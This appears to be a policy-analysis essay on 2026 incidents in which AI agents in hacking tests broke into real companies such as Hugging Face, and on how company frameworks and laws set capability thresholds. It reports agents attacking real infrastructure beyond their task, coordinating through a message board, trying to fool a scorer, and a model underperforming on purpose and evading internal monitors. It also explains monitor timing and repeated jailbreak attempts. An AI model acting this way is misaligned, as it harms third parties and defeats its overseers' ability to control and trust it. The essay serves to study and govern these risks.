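Anthropic changed its explanation of its own cases. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means scaffold. It pointed out that Claude had false information and showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as alignment issues, alongside the operational failure. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

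The later position is better, because a model doesn't need a goal of its own to be misaligned, and no Anthropic customer would want Claude to carry on after recognising that a database belonged to a stranger. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated explanations, still takes the simpler view and attributes the harm to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That explanation fits the internal research model fairly well but fits Opus 4.7 poorly.

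METR's outside review may settle more of these questions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. The review was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it, which gives METR considerably more time than the investigators had at OpenAI.

### How far a false belief excuses an attack

An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise has instructions to break in, so it needs to know where the exercise ends to avoid attacking real targets. The internal research model broke into a real company while it was mistaken about this, and stopped once it understood. Situational awareness can help a model hide bad behaviour from testers, but in this case having it from the start would presumably have prevented the break-in.

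But an agent doesn't need to be sure that a target is real before it stops. Let p be the probability that the target is real, H the harm if it is, and B the benefit of completing the exercise. Going on makes sense only if

p × H < B.

If the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, the agent should stop once p, the probability that it is on the real internet, exceeds 1%. Suppose the prompt justifies an initial p of 0.1%. The agent then sees something that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, such as a live company website with actual customers. By Bayes' rule, p rises to about 9%. The agent should then stop, even though a simulation is still more likely.

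The false prompt is a decent excuse for starting these attacks, but a weaker one for each step after the evidence began to change. Mythos 5 handled this worst, because once it had found an argument for the convenient answer, it never reconsidered the question.

An accurate belief about whether a target is real isn't enough to prevent harm either, as Opus 4.7 showed. Better awareness helps only if the model treats real targets differently from simulated ones.

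### The objection that these were only hacking tests

A sceptic can argue that these attacks were close to inevitable because the developers told models to hack, switched off the safeguards and failed to secure the test environments. OpenAI has some evidence for this view. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their ExploitGym task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

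The objection is right that ordinary customers were never at much risk from these particular failures, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the behaviour arose. The OpenAI agents that first attacked the package service and first left notes for each other were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for protein data, and nobody had asked them to hack anything.

Developers have to switch off safeguards to find out what a new model can do, so every powerful model spends some time without them, usually when people know least about it. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. By December, OpenAI's newer models could take over a defended simulated network in AISI's tests, so a containment failure now would involve stronger attackers than the one in July.

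The hundredfold reduction also has to be set against the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose it was 20,000, and that one agent in 5,000 would start a message board unprompted. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Only one agent needs to start a board, since the others just have to find it. If safeguards make each agent a hundred times less likely to start one, the chance that any agent in a batch does so falls to about 4%, which would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But over a hundred batches of that size, the chance that at least one agent starts a board is back at 98%.

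## Which capabilities company policies and laws act on

Rules on dangerous capabilities have mostly concerned what a developer must do before releasing a model, but most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rules also cover the five abilities very unevenly. OpenAI has a capability threshold for cyber-offence but not for persuasion, Google DeepMind has thresholds for both, and Anthropic has neither.

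### Four documents compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", which the company revised in September 2025. All three policies are voluntary.

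The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess the risks of cyber-offence, harmful manipulation, weapons and loss of control, and set their own levels of acceptable risk.

| Capability | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) |
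|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Companies must assess it |
| Persuasion | Absent | Absent | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Companies must assess harmful manipulation |
| Deception | Research topic | Part of a threshold | Part of a threshold | Relevant to loss of control |
| Self-proliferation | Research topic | Absent | Absent | Relevant to loss of control |
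| Situational awareness | Absent | Absent | Part of a threshold | Relevant to loss of control |

"Part of a threshold" means the ability counts only in combination with others. Anthropic's relevant threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Google DeepMind's covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

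A company can act on a capability that its policy leaves out. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the delay of Mythos among the decisions the company made to its own disadvantage. But without a published cyber threshold, outsiders can't tell when Anthropic would delay a model again, or accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't.

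### Why persuasion and replication lost their thresholds

In its original framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In the 2025 revision, it kept only categories in which the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo, and decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It now addresses persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its rules for customers and by investigating influence operations.

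The persuasion experiments partly support this decision, because the effect of a conversation mostly fades and few people answer a campaign's messages. The experiments don't support the idea that persuasion is especially hard to measure. Rules for customers also don't stop the owner of a popular chatbot from slanting its answers.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in 2025. Its threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. The company gives no number for "substantially", and because the effects fade, the verdict could also depend on how soon after a conversation it measures them. The company must keep assessing manipulation under this threshold, but it has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model meets it.

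Companies reduced the role of replication in their policies more gradually. Anthropic's first policy made it a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft of a model. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that didn't require ASL-3 in 2024, and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI made replication a research category in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes research categories as areas where understanding is limited or tests are inadequate. These categories also include sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and bypassing safety mechanisms.

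The lack of good tests is a weaker reason for having no self-replication threshold than it was in 2025, because Air and colleagues have measured the whole sequence from break-in to working copy. A better reason is that a model would probably cross a cyber threshold before it could replicate. In their experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 nearly always took over the target machine but rarely or never managed to set up a copy there. This argument works for OpenAI but not for Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold.

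*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misalignment inside the company. But it raises concerns about the cyber thresholds in particular, and objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The rating of GPT-6 Astra tested both points.

### How Astra became the first Critical model

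OpenAI has two levels for cyber-offence. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it meets one of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
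- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for those rated Critical. A group of staff reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

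On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI made the rating definite on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The main evidence was the expert-led tests in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI also cited Astra's results on exploit benchmarks. On a private benchmark built from 20 recent, serious browser flaws, Astra found two other, previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

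This evidence doesn't strictly meet the definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI extrapolated from a browser and an operating system, and the outside lab Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The rating is still sensible, because waiting until a model has broken into many critical systems would defeat the purpose of a threshold. Later results also support the rating. In November, a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, helped researchers build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In December, Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest company network, given only an objective.

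The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate standards of protection. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls. After the Hugging Face breach, it had also stopped some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI released Astra commercially on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. In that time, the company had written the standards and judged that its own model met them.

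### What the safeguards do

Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent user can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%.

OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards to the refusals, including classifiers that check for cyber misuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk. When someone tries eight times, the company also has a chance to notice each attempt.

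The ordinary version of Astra doesn't include its full cyber abilities. OpenAI gave those first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. GPT-6 Cyber went to a few vetted customers of a separate tier for authorised attack work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

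OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user asked for. When Astra uses tools, classifiers check its reasoning and actions, and can stop a task automatically. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's internal monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. For activity inside the company, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

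A response within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed most of a day to take control, but too slow against the 13-minute attack on an internet provider. The monitor also has to interpret what it reads correctly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform without being caught, it succeeded, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

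### Thresholds without a promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In 2026 the company replaced this commitment with two lists for each threshold, one of measures it plans to take itself and one of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It expects to carry out its own plans but can't promise to take the industry-wide measures alone.

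Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and would release something equally dangerous anyway, and weaker when the developer has a clear lead, because its pause would delay the danger.

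In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers think honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they value the new public risk reports. But they note that the reports still rely mostly on self-reporting, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, counts the loss of the unilateral promise among his main complaints about Anthropic.

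In November 2026 Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated AI research, so it is possible to see what follows. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to run at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. "Twice" here has an unusual meaning. If a year of normal progress multiplies effective computing power by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by

g × g = g².

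Anthropic's example has g = 9, so the doubled rate gives a factor of 81 rather than 18.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic points to the same conclusion.

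Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. If it leaves important information out of a risk report on such models, it must let at least one outside reviewer read a fuller version and comment publicly. The policy also includes plans for stronger security and for logging all critical development work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was considering a further update to preserve human control and admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise an acceleration.

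### What the law requires

Companies can change their voluntary policies at any time. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Laws change more slowly and carry penalties, but they cover individual capabilities in less detail. The main duties in the EU, California and New York apply to developers of the largest models.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
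|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Dangers named | Cyber-offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, weapons | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, models that evade control | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Much the same as California |
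| Time to report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

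For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. California's law still matters because it requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but this also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally.

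Only the EU's rules cover persuasion. None of the three laws has a numerical threshold for replication, though a model that copied itself to escape its developer would probably count as evading control under California's law. That law also makes it a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

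The Hugging Face breach fits these definitions badly. In California, loss of control is reportable as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents did try to fool what they took to be a scorer, but for that to qualify, someone would have to argue that it made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models that a developer hasn't put on the market, such as the one behind most of these agents.

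A state can also sue after a breach, as California did against OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a lawsuit can at best deter future breaches.

### Combinations that no threshold catches

Testing abilities one at a time can miss a system that is fairly good at everything. Suppose an operation needs four abilities, each of which has a threshold at a 90% success rate. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each crosses none of the thresholds but completes the operation in

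0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of attempts. Another model succeeds 95% of the time at one ability and 30% at the other three. It crosses a threshold and requires stronger safeguards, but it completes the operation less than 3% of the time.

Some thresholds already account for combinations of capabilities. OpenAI's second condition for Critical covers whole attacks, which require planning and stealth as well as skill at finding flaws. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems combines autonomy, subterfuge and access. But neither company lists persuasion, so neither has a threshold for an agent that gets into a network by talking an employee into helping. The agent that tried to get malware into myNetwork worked partly in this way.

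### Rules for models inside the company

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its internal monitoring on what it considered the riskiest uses of frontier models, and left out some training and testing in which models had tools. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had tools. It also promised to revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

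In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that the company can't yet meet that standard. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to test this isolation.

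These changes address what went wrong in July much better than a release threshold could. But they are OpenAI's own rules, and in June its staff misjudged an alert that had worked. Anthropic's policy gives it up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. That may be reasonable for a written analysis, but the agents took five days to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

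### When a model can fail a test on purpose

A capability threshold is useful only if tests can show when a model has crossed it. A model that recognises a test can hide an ability by underperforming, but it can't fake a working attack on a hardened browser. Situational awareness therefore casts doubt mainly on findings that a model is not dangerous.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. A model that has crossed it fails the test 20% of the time for ordinary reasons, and a model that hasn't always fails. If this model fails, the chance that it has nonetheless crossed the threshold is

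(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

If deliberate underperformance raised the failure rate of dangerous models to 60%, the chance would be about 20%. The developer would see the same test result in both cases.

OpenAI's decision in August is a partial answer, because the company imposed safeguards as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level and so didn't have to prove that Astra was dangerous. This works only if a model performs well enough to arouse suspicion, so it would miss one that hides its ability completely. Anthropic argues in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists as one limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

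Outside evaluators can look for warning signs that a company's own tests missed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can have confidential information removed from Apollo's reports, but it can't have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

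OpenAI has also suggested thresholds that don't depend on any single ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company proposes that developers agree on shared limits based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

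A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values. To go past the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models reliably.

A general measure like this could catch a model that is fairly good at everything, and it would apply before release. It would also be harder for companies to manipulate than a list of abilities they choose themselves, provided someone could check the values. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet verify the values it has published. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

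It would miss some gains in persuasion for the same reason. In Hackenburg's first study, picking the most promising of several draft replies worked well for the small open model, but this method doesn't change a model's perplexity.
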